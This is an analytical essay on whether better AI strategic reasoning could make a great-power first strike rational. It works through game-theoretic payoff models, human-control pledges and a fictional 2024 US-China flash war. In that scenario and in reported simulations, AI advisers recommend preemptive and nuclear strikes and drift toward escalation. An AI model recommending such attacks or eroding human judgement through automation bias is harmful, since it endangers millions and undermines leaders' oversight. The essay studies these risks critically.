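# Could better strategic reasoning by AI make it rational for a great power to attack its rival first?

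## What attacking first means, and where AI enters the decision

A state attacks first when it uses force against a rival that has not yet used force against it. Strategists have studied this choice especially carefully since 1945, because a mistake between nuclear-armed great powers could destroy both. Some strategists now fear that an artificial intelligence (AI) system with near-perfect strategic reasoning and very good information would advise a great power to strike a capable rival before the rival strikes or grows stronger. To judge whether that fear is justified, we need some terms from deterrence theory and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. We also need to know how military headquarters use AI now.

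### Reasons for attacking first

A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's assault on Egypt on 5 June 1967, though some scholars dispute the label. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later, although no attack by the rival is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is an example, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and Israel wanted to stop it from getting one. A state makes an opportunistic attack because it expects to gain from it whatever the rival intends, as when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931.

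Attackers rarely admit to opportunism. Japanese operatives blew up a section of railway near Mukden, and Japan blamed China and conquered Manchuria in the name of self-defence. Whatever the sponsors of an attack call it, it helps to ask what evidence their case would need. A case for preemption depends on what the rival will do in the coming hours or days. A case for prevention depends on a forecast, which may span years, that the rival will grow stronger and would use its strength. A case for an opportunistic attack depends only on confidence in an easy victory, whatever the rival is planning.

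### What "rational" means

In game theory, a payoff is a number for how good or bad an outcome is by the actor's own standards. An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by how likely the actor thinks it is. A rational actor picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose a leader scores continued peace at 0, a war in which her own state strikes first at −20, and a war in which the rival strikes first at −60. Striking gives her −20, while waiting gives her −60 multiplied by the probability that the rival will attack. She should therefore strike if that probability is above one in three and wait if it is below. At 10 per cent, for example, waiting is worth −6, and at 50 per cent it is worth −30.

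The gap of 40 between −20 and −60 is the first-strike advantage, meaning how much better off a state is if it strikes before its rival than if the rival strikes it first. An advantage of 40 looks large, yet it gives the leader no reason to attack a rival she believes to be peaceful, because peace at 0 beats either war. It matters only once she fears an attack. (That is the preemptive case. A preventive argument would lower the value of waiting by adding a worse future to it, and an opportunistic one would need the payoff from striking to be above 0.)

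The rival is making the same calculation, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. If both states have the payoffs above and both wait, each gets 0. A state that switched to striking would get −20, so both waiting is an equilibrium. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and one can be worse for everyone than another.

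A rational choice can still be unwise, because it rests on the leader's beliefs, which may be wrong. Singer (2026) recalls in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the belief that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker helped to hurry Europe into the First World War. Those technologies in fact favoured the defender, and four years of trench warfare followed. A rational choice can also be morally wrong, since a leader who gives no weight to deaths on the other side can be perfectly rational in this sense. It may also be illegal. The United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and most contemporary scholars treat preventive war as aggression, however much the attacker might gain.

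### Deterrence and the forces that survive

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it gains. It depends on the rival's expectations, so a weapon that the rival has never heard of can't deter it.

The hardest problem for deterrence is the disarming strike, a first strike that destroys the rival's means of retaliation. If such a strike is possible, the threat to hit back is empty. States protect themselves with a second-strike capability, which means forces that would survive a first strike and could retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving. The surviving force only has to be large enough to hurt the attacker, so it can be much smaller than the attacker's own. Singer puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, 16 per cent of the United States' 3,700, and observes that China has still maintained deterrence.

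Forces that would survive a first strike weaken the case for launching one. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the rival puts enough of its missiles to sea that a war in which the leader strikes first now scores −55, while a war in which the rival strikes first stays at −60. The first-strike advantage shrinks from 40 to 5. The leader would now have to be about 92 per cent sure of an attack (55 divided by 60) before striking made sense, up from one chance in three.

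Strategic stability is a condition in which no side has a strong incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Crises are the most important test because they raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. The balance is fragile if a side would strike first once it put that chance at one in three, but it can survive many false alarms if the threshold is 92 per cent.

Diplomats now also use "strategic stability" more loosely, in ways that don't indicate whether a first strike would benefit the attacker. After meeting in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments both announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that the Chinese version includes respect for China's "core interests", among them Taiwan, while the White House paired the phrase with trade deals and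 left Taiwan out of its account.

### Where AI enters

A decision to attack first depends on judgements about how likely the rival is to attack, what a strike would destroy and what retaliation would follow, though few leaders write these out as a table of payoffs. AI has begun to shape those judgements.

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could affect a decision to go to war. First, an AI system could act on its own and start a war that no person had chosen, for example if an automated defence answered a cyberattack, or if uncrewed submarines from two navies collided and escalated. Second, an AI adviser could give predictions and recommendations to leaders who remain free to refuse them. The fear that better reasoning would favour attack is mainly about advisers, since it supposes a leader who hears a recommendation and has to decide whether the reasoning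 behind it is sound.

Much of the technology needed for AI to advise on war already exists. AI contributes to decisions about war indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. Erskine and Miller cite reports that Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, and contractors working with American special forces have also tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. In late 2024 the AI companies Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each partnered with defence or technology firms to bring their models into national security work. One product of these deals, a version of Meta's Llama model adapted by Scale AI, was advertised as helping users plan operations and understand an adversary's vulnerabilities.

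Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is putting its AI effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. They write that nuclear applications are "taking a back seat", though some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. According to Singer, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war, with AI helping to track and sort them. All of that came after the decision to fight, and Singer finds no sign that AI contributed to that decision. He writes that China's armed forces also want AI as a decision aid for fast conventional attacks. A study of more than 9,000 of their AI-related requests for proposals found none for a project on nuclear decisions.

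Singer thinks AI advice would count for very little with political leaders. Responding to alarm over simulated crises in which language models readily used nuclear weapons, he argues that no leader would hand over the most important decision of a lifetime to a machine, or follow one against his or her own judgement. Autocrats, he argues, would be the least willing; in China, one man holds the authority to launch. Erskine and Miller are less comfortable, pointing to automation bias, the human tendency to trust and accept what a computer produces. They expect AI to contribute more directly to decisions on going to war, which they call "imminent and inevitable", though they grant that the proposal is still speculative.

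Singer's argument is persuasive for a leader who has already decided and then receives contrary advice from a machine, but it applies less well when the machine helped her decide. Under the first set of payoffs, the tipping point is a one-in-three chance of attack. If an AI-assisted warning system raises the estimated chance from 20 per cent to 50 per cent, striking becomes the better choice. The leader still gives the order, and she may feel that she relied only on her own judgement.

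Time pressure makes this worse. Singer puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming nuclear strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Boost-glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut it to less than ten minutes, leaving a leader little chance to ask where a probability came from.

### What governments have said about human control

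Several nuclear powers have said that people will stay in charge of nuclear use. In 2022 the United States wrote the pledge into its Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of its nuclear policy. That year it also joined Britain and France in a promise to "maintain human control", submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2024 a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a non-binding document with similar language, supported by 61 states. Two months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. The American defence authorization act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, meaning that no action goes ahead unless a person takes part in the decision.

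Erskine and Miller read this record as an international consensus, but the consensus covers only a principle, and the national pledges they describe come from four of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Britain, France and China. Scharre and Depp call the 2024 agreement a valuable first step with much work still to do. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) concludes more bluntly that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitments to renounce one. An American statute binds at most the United States, and Congress can change it. The Biden–Xi understanding is a statement by two leaders, one of whom has left office.

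Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 produced further statements but no firmer ones. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The listed outcomes did not include human control of nuclear weapons. On 19 November Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders gave no time frame for the dialogue and announced no arms-control commitments.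 The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, New START, had expired in February without a replacement.

The broadest statement came a day after the summit. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is wider than the 2024 understanding because it also covers conventional war, but it is vaguer. Bessent's words in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention nuclear weapons, and the account is American. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

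Even if these promises were binding, they would not restrict the use of AI as an adviser. A president who orders a strike after reading and agreeing with a machine's recommendation has kept a human in the loop. The American pledge comes closest to covering advice, because it requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. But an analyst who checks a machine's assessment and passes it on would seem to satisfy that requirement. Erskine and Miller describe this gap as a blind spot in regulation, because negotiators have concentrated on weapons and targeting and have rarely discussed limits on the use of AI in deciding whether to go to war.

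## The argument that better reasoning favours attack

A leader can keep full control of her forces and still attack because an AI advised it, so it matters whether such advice could ever be sound. The argument that it could be has five premises and a conclusion, each followed by a question that would test it.

1. The AI adviser reasons about strategy almost without error. *How do AI advisers reason when researchers put them in simulated crises?*
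2. It knows the forces of both sides and can predict their likely choices. *Can any adviser know that much about a rival that hides and bluffs?*
3. For each state, striking first is better than being struck first. *How much of the rival's force would survive to retaliate?*
4. The rival has an equally good adviser and knows all this. *What should each side do once it takes the other's reasoning into account?*
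5. Neither side can bind itself to wait. *Could treaties, inspections or AI itself make a promise to wait believable?*
6. Therefore each adviser recommends attack. *Have leaders who faced similar reasons to attack done so?*

The strongest form of the argument starts with two great powers that both prefer peace to war, but would each much rather strike first than be struck. One state's adviser sees that the rival might attack out of fear alone, and that the rival has the same worry. Neither state can reassure the other by promising to wait, because a state that planned to attack would make the same promise. Each side's fear therefore adds to the other's, and two advisers who follow this reasoning to its end will both recommend striking first.

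According to this argument, better reasoning makes an attack more likely because doubt has often held leaders back. A president who suspects that her intelligence is wrong, or that her generals have promised too much, will tend to wait. An AI adviser with near-perfect judgement and very good information would remove those doubts, and it might also find a workable plan of attack that human staff had missed.

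Even so, the five premises don't establish the conclusion. The third compares two wars and leaves out peace, which was better than both in the earlier example. The conclusion doesn't follow from the advisers being equally good, either. If they reason alike, each should expect the other to recommend whatever it recommends itself, whether that is attacking or waiting. There has to be some other reason not to wait, such as signs that the rival is preparing to strike, a forecast of decline, or an attack promising enough to be better than peace.

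Some AI specialists expect better reasoning to favour peace. According to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), they suggest that a purely intelligence-based system in Washington or Beijing could conclude that the two countries threaten each other far less than a failure to cooperate threatens both. Such a system would count the gains from trade, from stopping climate change and pandemics, and from stability in regions where both do business. This is only a possibility, because the conclusion depends on what the system's users ask it to value. A system that reasoned flawlessly but valued only relative military power could recommend something else from the same facts.

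### Fear, decline and opportunity

The argument has three versions, which match the three kinds of attack. They share a conclusion but need different things to be true.

| Version | What must be true | What need not be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fear (preemptive attack) | The rival is likely enough to attack soon; striking first is clearly better than being struck; no promise to wait would be believable | That war is better than peace; that the rival is growing stronger |
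| Decline (preventive attack) | The rival will grow stronger, may well use its strength and cannot bind itself not to; war now is better than what probably lies ahead | That the rival plans to attack soon; that it has an AI adviser |
| Opportunity (opportunistic attack) | Attacking leaves the state better off than peace would, even after any retaliation | That the rival is hostile, frightened or growing; that promises are worthless |

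Only the fear version uses all the premises, because it is the only one in which the danger comes from what each side expects the other to do. It is also the one in which a message or a pause might prevent an attack. For example, if the rival is arming its bombers because it has misread an exercise, calling off the exercise may remove the reason to attack.

In the decline version, the rival may be entirely peaceful today, but its future leaders could break any promise it makes now not to exploit the strength it will have in ten years. The political scientist James Fearon counts this commitment problem among the few reasons why rational states would fight. Satellite pictures of fuelled bombers would not help the adviser much in this version, because it depends on a long-range forecast.

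A newer form of the decline version concerns a rival that is close to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. If it mainly spread those capabilities, a war against one rival would leave most of the danger in place.

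The opportunity version is the simplest and the most demanding. It replaces the third premise with a much stronger one, that attacking is better than peace. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that premise will almost always require a disarming strike. This version doesn't depend on what the rival fears, and the rival could not remove the danger by promising not to attack first.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, has drawn together results from experiments and wargames on how conflicts escalate. Alnajar, reviewing the 2026 book that contains her chapter, quotes her conclusion that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". This suggests that people who worry about AI and war may be wrong to concentrate on fear, as they tend to. Overconfidence belongs to the opportunity version, and a precise machine forecast of easy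 victory seems likely to produce it. Schneider's evidence is about people, though, and a machine that reasoned almost without error would not overestimate the chance of victory. The risk is greatest when an AI adviser is accurate enough for leaders to trust but less accurate than they believe.

### Why a capable rival cuts both ways

A rival's strength makes both waiting and attacking more dangerous, because a stronger rival can do more damage whether it strikes first or retaliates. Yet the argument is usually about a capable rival, as though its strength were obviously a reason to attack it.

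Which effect is larger depends on whether the rival's forces could survive a first strike. Suppose the rival doubles its bomber force but parks every aircraft on two airfields within easy reach. The new bombers would make a surprise attack by the rival much worse, but a single successful raid could destroy them all, so the case for striking first becomes stronger. If the rival had spent the same money on missile submarines, the case would have become weaker, as it did in the earlier example when the rival sent its missiles to sea. An adviser that reported only that the rival's power had doubled would have left out how vulnerable the new forces were, which decides whether the case for attack is stronger or weaker.

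The same is true of the rival's AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains that long-range precision strikes and the tracking of enemy troops both depend on networks that gather and analyse data. A rival with better networks can therefore hit harder, but it can also see an attack coming. This creates a tension in the argument, because the second and fourth premises together imply that the rival's adviser knows nearly everything. Such an adviser will probably notice preparations for an attack, and the rival can then scatter its forces or put them on alert, which would remove much of the benefit of striking first.

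A supporter of the argument could reply that a state may see an attack coming and still be unable to stop it, especially if the missiles arrive within minutes, and that a rival which sees the preparations may decide to strike first itself. Both replies have some force, so good information on both sides could encourage or discourage a first strike. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* also leaves the question open. It argues that new technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which creates incentives to strike first, but that rivals may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance, although it is not yet clear how.

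### Von Neumann and the case for early war

The best-known precedent for the argument comes from John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and build the first atomic bombs. In 1950 he is supposed to have said of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

The source for this famous remark is an obituary of von Neumann that the journalist Clay Blair wrote for *Life* magazine in February 1957, about seven years after von Neumann supposedly made it. Blair did not say who had heard it, or where, and von Neumann could no longer confirm it or say whether he had been joking. The obituary is reasonable evidence that people who knew him thought he favoured preventive war, but weak evidence for his exact words.

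The beliefs behind the remark are better documented. In a November 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann judged an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union very probable. He concluded that the United States should arm as fast as it could, a much milder proposal than bombing Moscow.

In Blair's account, von Neumann made a version of the argument from decline. He thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable, and that the United States would do better to fight while it was far ahead in atomic weapons. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, so by 1950 each year of delay would give it a larger arsenal. If war was certain, the reasoning is hard to fault. But that certainty came from a political forecast, which game theory could not prove. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without the war he expected.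 This shows how an exceptionally able reasoner could reach a disastrous recommendation from one overconfident premise, though it does not prove that the risk of war was small in 1950.

Like von Neumann, Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air War College argued for attacking Russia first, but American leaders did not take their advice. Time's *The Five Nests* describes how Anderson lectured officers for three or four hours at a stretch on the advisability of an atomic attack. When a reporter asked him to go on the record, he denied that he advocated preventive war. "We're at war, damn it," he said. By claiming that the war had already begun, he avoided the hardest part of his case, which was justifying an attack with a forecast.

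### The flash war of 2024

Three serving American officers wrote fiction in which AI advisers recommend such attacks. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an article from the National Defense University's press (NDU Press), describes an imagined two-hour war between the United States and China on 17 May 2024. Each country has an AI system, called EARS in the United States and AMAS in China, that recommends actions to its leaders but cannot authorise lethal force. The Pentagon put EARS into service before it finished testing the system.

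The crisis starts at 4.35 in the morning, when a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship in the South China Sea and sinks it, along with a secret weapons package. An American carrier group happens to enter the region ten minutes later. China has connected AMAS directly to its non-lethal systems, so logistics networks start up and satellites change orbit without anyone ordering it. EARS flags this as a possible prelude to an attack on islands held by American allies and recommends a stronger posture to deter it. At 5.15 American leaders order a show of force.

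AMAS in turn interprets the show of force as preparation for an American strike and recommends a limited preemptive attack on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases. Chinese leaders approve it at 5.20. Seven seconds later, EARS warns that hypersonic missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. It correctly predicts that China will retaliate in kind but spare the American homeland. Millions of people are dead by 6.24.

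This is the fear version of the argument, but with the second premise missing. Each system has an enormous amount of data and still gets the rival's intentions wrong. The United States was trying to deter an attack that China had not planned, and China was trying to forestall an attack that the United States had not planned. Had either adviser known what the other side intended, it would have had no reason to recommend the first strike. (The nuclear recommendation is a separate matter, because the war had already started.)

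A story can't show how likely such a war is, and Price and colleagues chose the coincidences that lead to war in this one. Their explanation of why leaders would follow the machines' advice is more useful. People trust a map application because its routes are normally good, although few of them know how it picks a route. Investment firms use trading algorithms that their own engineers can't fully explain, because the algorithms make money on average. A leader under time pressure might likewise follow an AI adviser with a strong record, despite a small chance that its advice would lead to catastrophe.

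Price and colleagues did not conclude that sound reasoning favours attack. They thought the disaster in their story would probably have been avoided if each system had recommended talking to the other side, and that AI could reduce the chance of war if it made the situation clearer without making it more volatile. The measures they suggested included an international norm against ever letting such systems recommend a strategic attack.

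Armed forces have since adopted some of the tools in the story. American forces used AI to sort targets and build strike packages in the war with Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) notes that NATO announced in August that its Maven Smart System was fully operational. NATO headquarters have used the system in exercises to follow events and speed up decisions. These uses are still some way from advising a president to start a war.

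### Mazarr's machine strategists

Michael Mazarr, a strategist published by the research organisation RAND, goes further than the three officers. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) considers a "radical future" in which AI models guide national strategy and play mostly against other models. He doubts that leaders will ever hand over such decisions completely. But he sees evidence that people already surrender their judgement to AI when problems are tiring and uncertain, and he thinks leaders may be afraid to take back control once events move at machine speed.

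To explore this, Mazarr gave strategic scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had the models react to one another's moves, and discussed the results with them. The exercises suggested a contest in which AI agents trade dozens of moves a day, each looking for an advantage. Even models that were aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn towards conflict as they responded to each other. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from only a few scenarios and models.

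Mazarr's introduction describes a different danger from the one in the numbered premises, and he does not claim there that attacking first is rational. In the premises, an adviser surveys the whole situation and concludes that war now is the best choice available. In Mazarr's contests, two states could reach the edge of war through a long series of small moves, even if neither side's model ever recommended war.

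## Write down the game and find its equilibria

Anyone who claims that attacking is rational is making a claim about payoffs and should be able to write them down. The earlier example did this mainly for one leader, who assigned a probability to the rival's attack. A table of payoffs lets us follow both sides' choices at once.

### The payoffs for waiting and striking

Suppose two states in a crisis must each choose whether to wait or strike, without seeing the other's choice. Let q be the chance that a strike disarms a rival that waits. The attacker gets 20 if its strike succeeds and −100 if it fails, because the surviving forces retaliate. The expected payoff from striking a waiting rival is therefore 20q − 100(1 − q). If both strike, each gets −100, and a state that waits while its rival strikes gets −120. In each cell below, the state's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

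| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0, 0 | −120, 20q − 100(1 − q) |
| State strikes | 20q − 100(1 − q), −120 | −100, −100 |

At q = 0.5, striking a waiting rival is worth −40. If the rival is going to wait, the state does better to wait as well, since 0 beats −40. If the rival is going to strike, the state does better to strike too, since −100 beats −120. The rival faces the same payoffs, so there are two equilibria, peace and mutual attack. (There is also an unstable equilibrium in which each side strikes at random, with exactly the probability that makes the other indifferent.)

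A state that doesn't know what its rival will do can make two mistakes. Striking a rival that would have waited lowers its payoff by 40, while waiting for a rival that strikes lowers it by 20. Striking is therefore best only if the rival is more than twice as likely to strike as to wait, so the probability of a strike must be above 2/3. At q = 0.8, striking a waiting rival gives a payoff of −4, only 4 less than peace, and the threshold falls to 1/6. Above q = 5/6, striking a waiting rival is better than peace, so striking is best whatever the rival does.

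| Chance of disarming the rival (q) | Payoff from striking a waiting rival | Strike if the chance of attack is above | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 5/6 | Peace, mutual attack |
| 0.5 | −40 | 2/3 | Peace, mutual attack |
| 0.8 | −4 | 1/6 | Peace, mutual attack |
| 0.9 | 8 | Any level | Mutual attack only |

Below 5/6, better reasoning alone does not determine which of the two equilibria occurs. Perfect advisers on both sides can work out that their own state should do whatever its rival does, but not what the rival will do. Both states prefer peace, which is a good reason to expect it but does not prove that it will happen.

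When q is above 5/6, each side should attack, but a human staff officer would reach that conclusion as surely as a superhuman adviser. The result depends on the payoffs, not on the quality of the reasoning. AI could still matter by raising q, for example by finding hidden missiles, but how large q could be depends on weapons and sensors. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, yet both end up at −100 when they could have had 0 if neither attacked.

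Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used a wait-or-strike table of this kind to examine American weapons plans in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called the threshold probability the "critical risk" and argued that the United States should want the Soviet Union's to be high. One of his examples was a proposal to put missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would add little to deterrence, because a surprise attack could destroy them. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging, so the Soviet Union would need less evidence of an American attack before it struck.

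The same thing happens in the table if a state acquires weapons that are dangerous only when it uses them first. Suppose these weapons lower the rival's payoff from −120 to −180 when the rival waits and the state strikes. At q = 0.5, the rival's threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3, although its own strike is no more likely to succeed. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) later assessed American and Soviet forces in the same way, by comparing how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited. Ellsberg made only a modest claim for such a framework, calling it "a machine for asking useful questions".

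Suppose only one side can disarm the other, with q at 0.9 for the first state and 0.5 for its rival. Whatever the rival does, the first state gains by striking. The rival's adviser predicts this and recommends striking too, so both states get −100. If the first state had visibly given up enough of its ability to strike to lower its q to 0.5, peace would have been an equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a state to a business partner who should buy the other a padlock for their shared vault, because otherwise they can't do business.

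States may still have a reason to keep such forces. In the models in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First* (Wagner 1991), a state plans attacks on its adversary's nuclear weapons even though it doesn't expect to launch them confidently. It does this so that the adversary will believe it might launch them as a last resort. That belief could deter the adversary from pressing a crisis too far, but in the table above it would also bring the adversary closer to its threshold.

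### Whether fear can feed on itself

A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder thinks that *he* is about to, and so on. Schelling described this problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked whether rounds of suspicion could turn a small temptation to strike into a reason for two rational players to attack.

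Schelling's first answer was that they could not. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through madness, a mistake or hidden motives, and let both sides know these chances. Suppose q = 0.8, where the threshold is 1/6, and each side has a 10 per cent chance of attacking irrationally. The rival then faces a 10 per cent risk, which is below its threshold, so it has no reason to attack out of fear. An adviser can see this, and the chance of attack stays at 10 per cent however many rounds of "he thinks I think" it works through.

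If the chance of an irrational attack is 20 per cent instead, each side should strike at once. This risk doesn't affect either side's choice until it passes the threshold, after which both attack. Only one side needs to be over the threshold. If one state would never attack irrationally but its rival has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the first state strikes in self-defence, and the rival, expecting this, strikes too.

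This is reassuring about perfect reasoners, but it rests on the generous assumptions that both sides know the size of the risk and that both choose peace whenever they can see it is the best outcome for each of them. The second assumption settles in advance which equilibrium the two sides choose.

Schelling did find that fear can grow if the householder shoots from nervousness rather than calculation. Each man's fear then makes the other more likely to shoot, which makes the first man more afraid. Something similar can happen to calm governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. A government that demands less evidence before it responds will miss fewer attacks but launch more by mistake. If its rival becomes more likely to attack, it will usually accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real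 attack. The rival is then in greater danger and does the same.

How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Their chances of attacking settle at 4 per cent each. If each adds nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 20 per cent, which at q = 0.8 is enough to make a deliberate first strike the better choice. If each adds a full point or more, the chances keep rising until an attack is certain.

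Schelling concluded from his version that if two sides have the same risk of irrational attack and choose a common standard of warning, they would do best to agree to have no warning system at all. Better technology is an alternative, because it can reduce both kinds of error instead of trading one for the other. An AI system that could tell seagulls from bombers more reliably would make peace more secure, provided that leaders didn't respond by acting on weaker evidence.

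A perfect adviser doesn't make its government reason perfectly. Schelling pointed out that a group whose members have different values may decide by vote, and that the result may depend on who is present. As the danger grows, more members favour attack, so a majority for it becomes more likely. The rival then has to respond to that risk, even if every member is rational.

Fear can spread between perfect reasoners too, if each has private information, such as knowledge of its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call the result a Hobbesian trap, after Thomas Hobbes. He thought that most people would stay at peace if they could be sure of others, but that they cannot tell the wicked from the rest.

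Suppose each government could be any of 100 types, all equally likely, and only the government itself knows which. Ten types would attack whatever they expected. Another 15 would attack if they put the chance of being attacked at 10 per cent or more, another 25 would do so at 25 per cent, and the remaining 50 at 50 per cent. The first ten types create a 10 per cent risk, which is enough to make the next 15 attack. That raises the risk to 25 per cent, so the next 25 attack too. The risk is then 50 per cent, and the remaining 50 also attack. No type has reasoned badly, yet 90 of the 100 attack only because they fear being attacked.

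A small difference in the risk that prompts a group to attack can change the outcome. If the group of 15 needed a risk of 11 per cent before attacking, it could safely wait, and so could everyone above it. Baliga and Sjöström add that costly signals, or even plain talk, may help, but that in general only a binding treaty removes the trap.

### Almost perfect information

The best-known formal treatment suggests that very good information may not be enough to escape this problem, even if an AI adviser left the rival little to hide. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008 working paper; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2010) compares two otherwise identical games. In one, both sides know exactly what peace is worth. In the other, each side has its own extremely accurate but imperfect estimate and can't see the other's.

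In the game with exact knowledge, peace is an equilibrium as long as neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. With the payoffs in the table, this holds when q is below 5/6. A state's payoff from being struck while it waits doesn't affect this condition, because neither side strikes in that equilibrium.

Suppose each state's estimate of peace is private, and one state's estimate puts it exactly on the border between waiting and striking. The rival's estimate is about as likely to be slightly lower as slightly higher, so the state must assume a roughly even chance that the rival will strike. If its threshold for striking is below 1/2, it should strike. The border then moves to a higher estimate, and the same reasoning applies to a state at the new border, until even states with quite a high estimate of peace strike.

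Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, once each side has even the slightest private doubt, peace between equal rivals survives only if a state would lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than it would gain by striking, rather than waiting, when the rival attacks. At q = 0.5, a state would lose 40 by attacking a peaceful rival and gain 20 by striking an attacking one, so peace survives. At q = 0.8, the loss is only 4 and the gain is still 20, so peace collapses. The loss and the gain are equal at q = 2/3, so between 2/3 and 5/6 peace is an equilibrium in the table but does not survive private doubt.

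This holds however accurate the estimates become, unless they are perfect. It is the best formal support for the fear that two excellent advisers could reason their way into war, but only when q is between 2/3 and 5/6. Below 2/3, peace survives small doubts, and above 5/6, doubt isn't needed to explain the war. The result also depends on the assumption that the two sides can only wait or attack, since Chassang and Padró i Miquel deliberately set bargaining aside.

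Private doubt also changes the effect of new weapons. With exact knowledge, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to keep, because they make war worse for an attacker. But when each side has only a private estimate, new weapons can make war more likely if they do more harm to a state that waits than to one that strikes. The weapons in the earlier example, which lowered the payoff from waiting under attack to −180, would have this effect if both sides had them. At q = 0.5, a state would then gain 80 by striking an attacking rival rather than waiting, and peace would no longer survive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel still expect the most destructive weapons to make peace safer, because after a nuclear war it would hardly matter who had struck first.

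### When a state can back down

So far each state has had only two choices, but a government that expects an attack can also back down. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studies games with this third choice and shows that they can be completely stable even though striking first has an advantage. Powell argues that backing down may be less bad than a first strike, which older reasoning held might be the least bad option for a leader who thought war likely enough.

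Suppose that backing down gives a state a payoff of −30, and that the rival then leaves it alone. At q = 0.5, striking gives −40 at best, so backing down is always better than striking. The state should wait if it thinks the chance of attack is below one in four, and back down if the chance is higher. Mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium, because a state that expects an attack would rather back down.

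At q = 0.8, being able to back down for a payoff of −30 doesn't entirely remove the danger of a first strike. If the state puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent, striking is worth about −23, waiting −24 and backing down −30. Striking remains the best choice between about 17 and 27 per cent. That range disappears only if backing down is worth more than −20. A state might lose that little by backing down in a dispute over a distant island, but it would lose more by giving in to a demand that threatened its survival.

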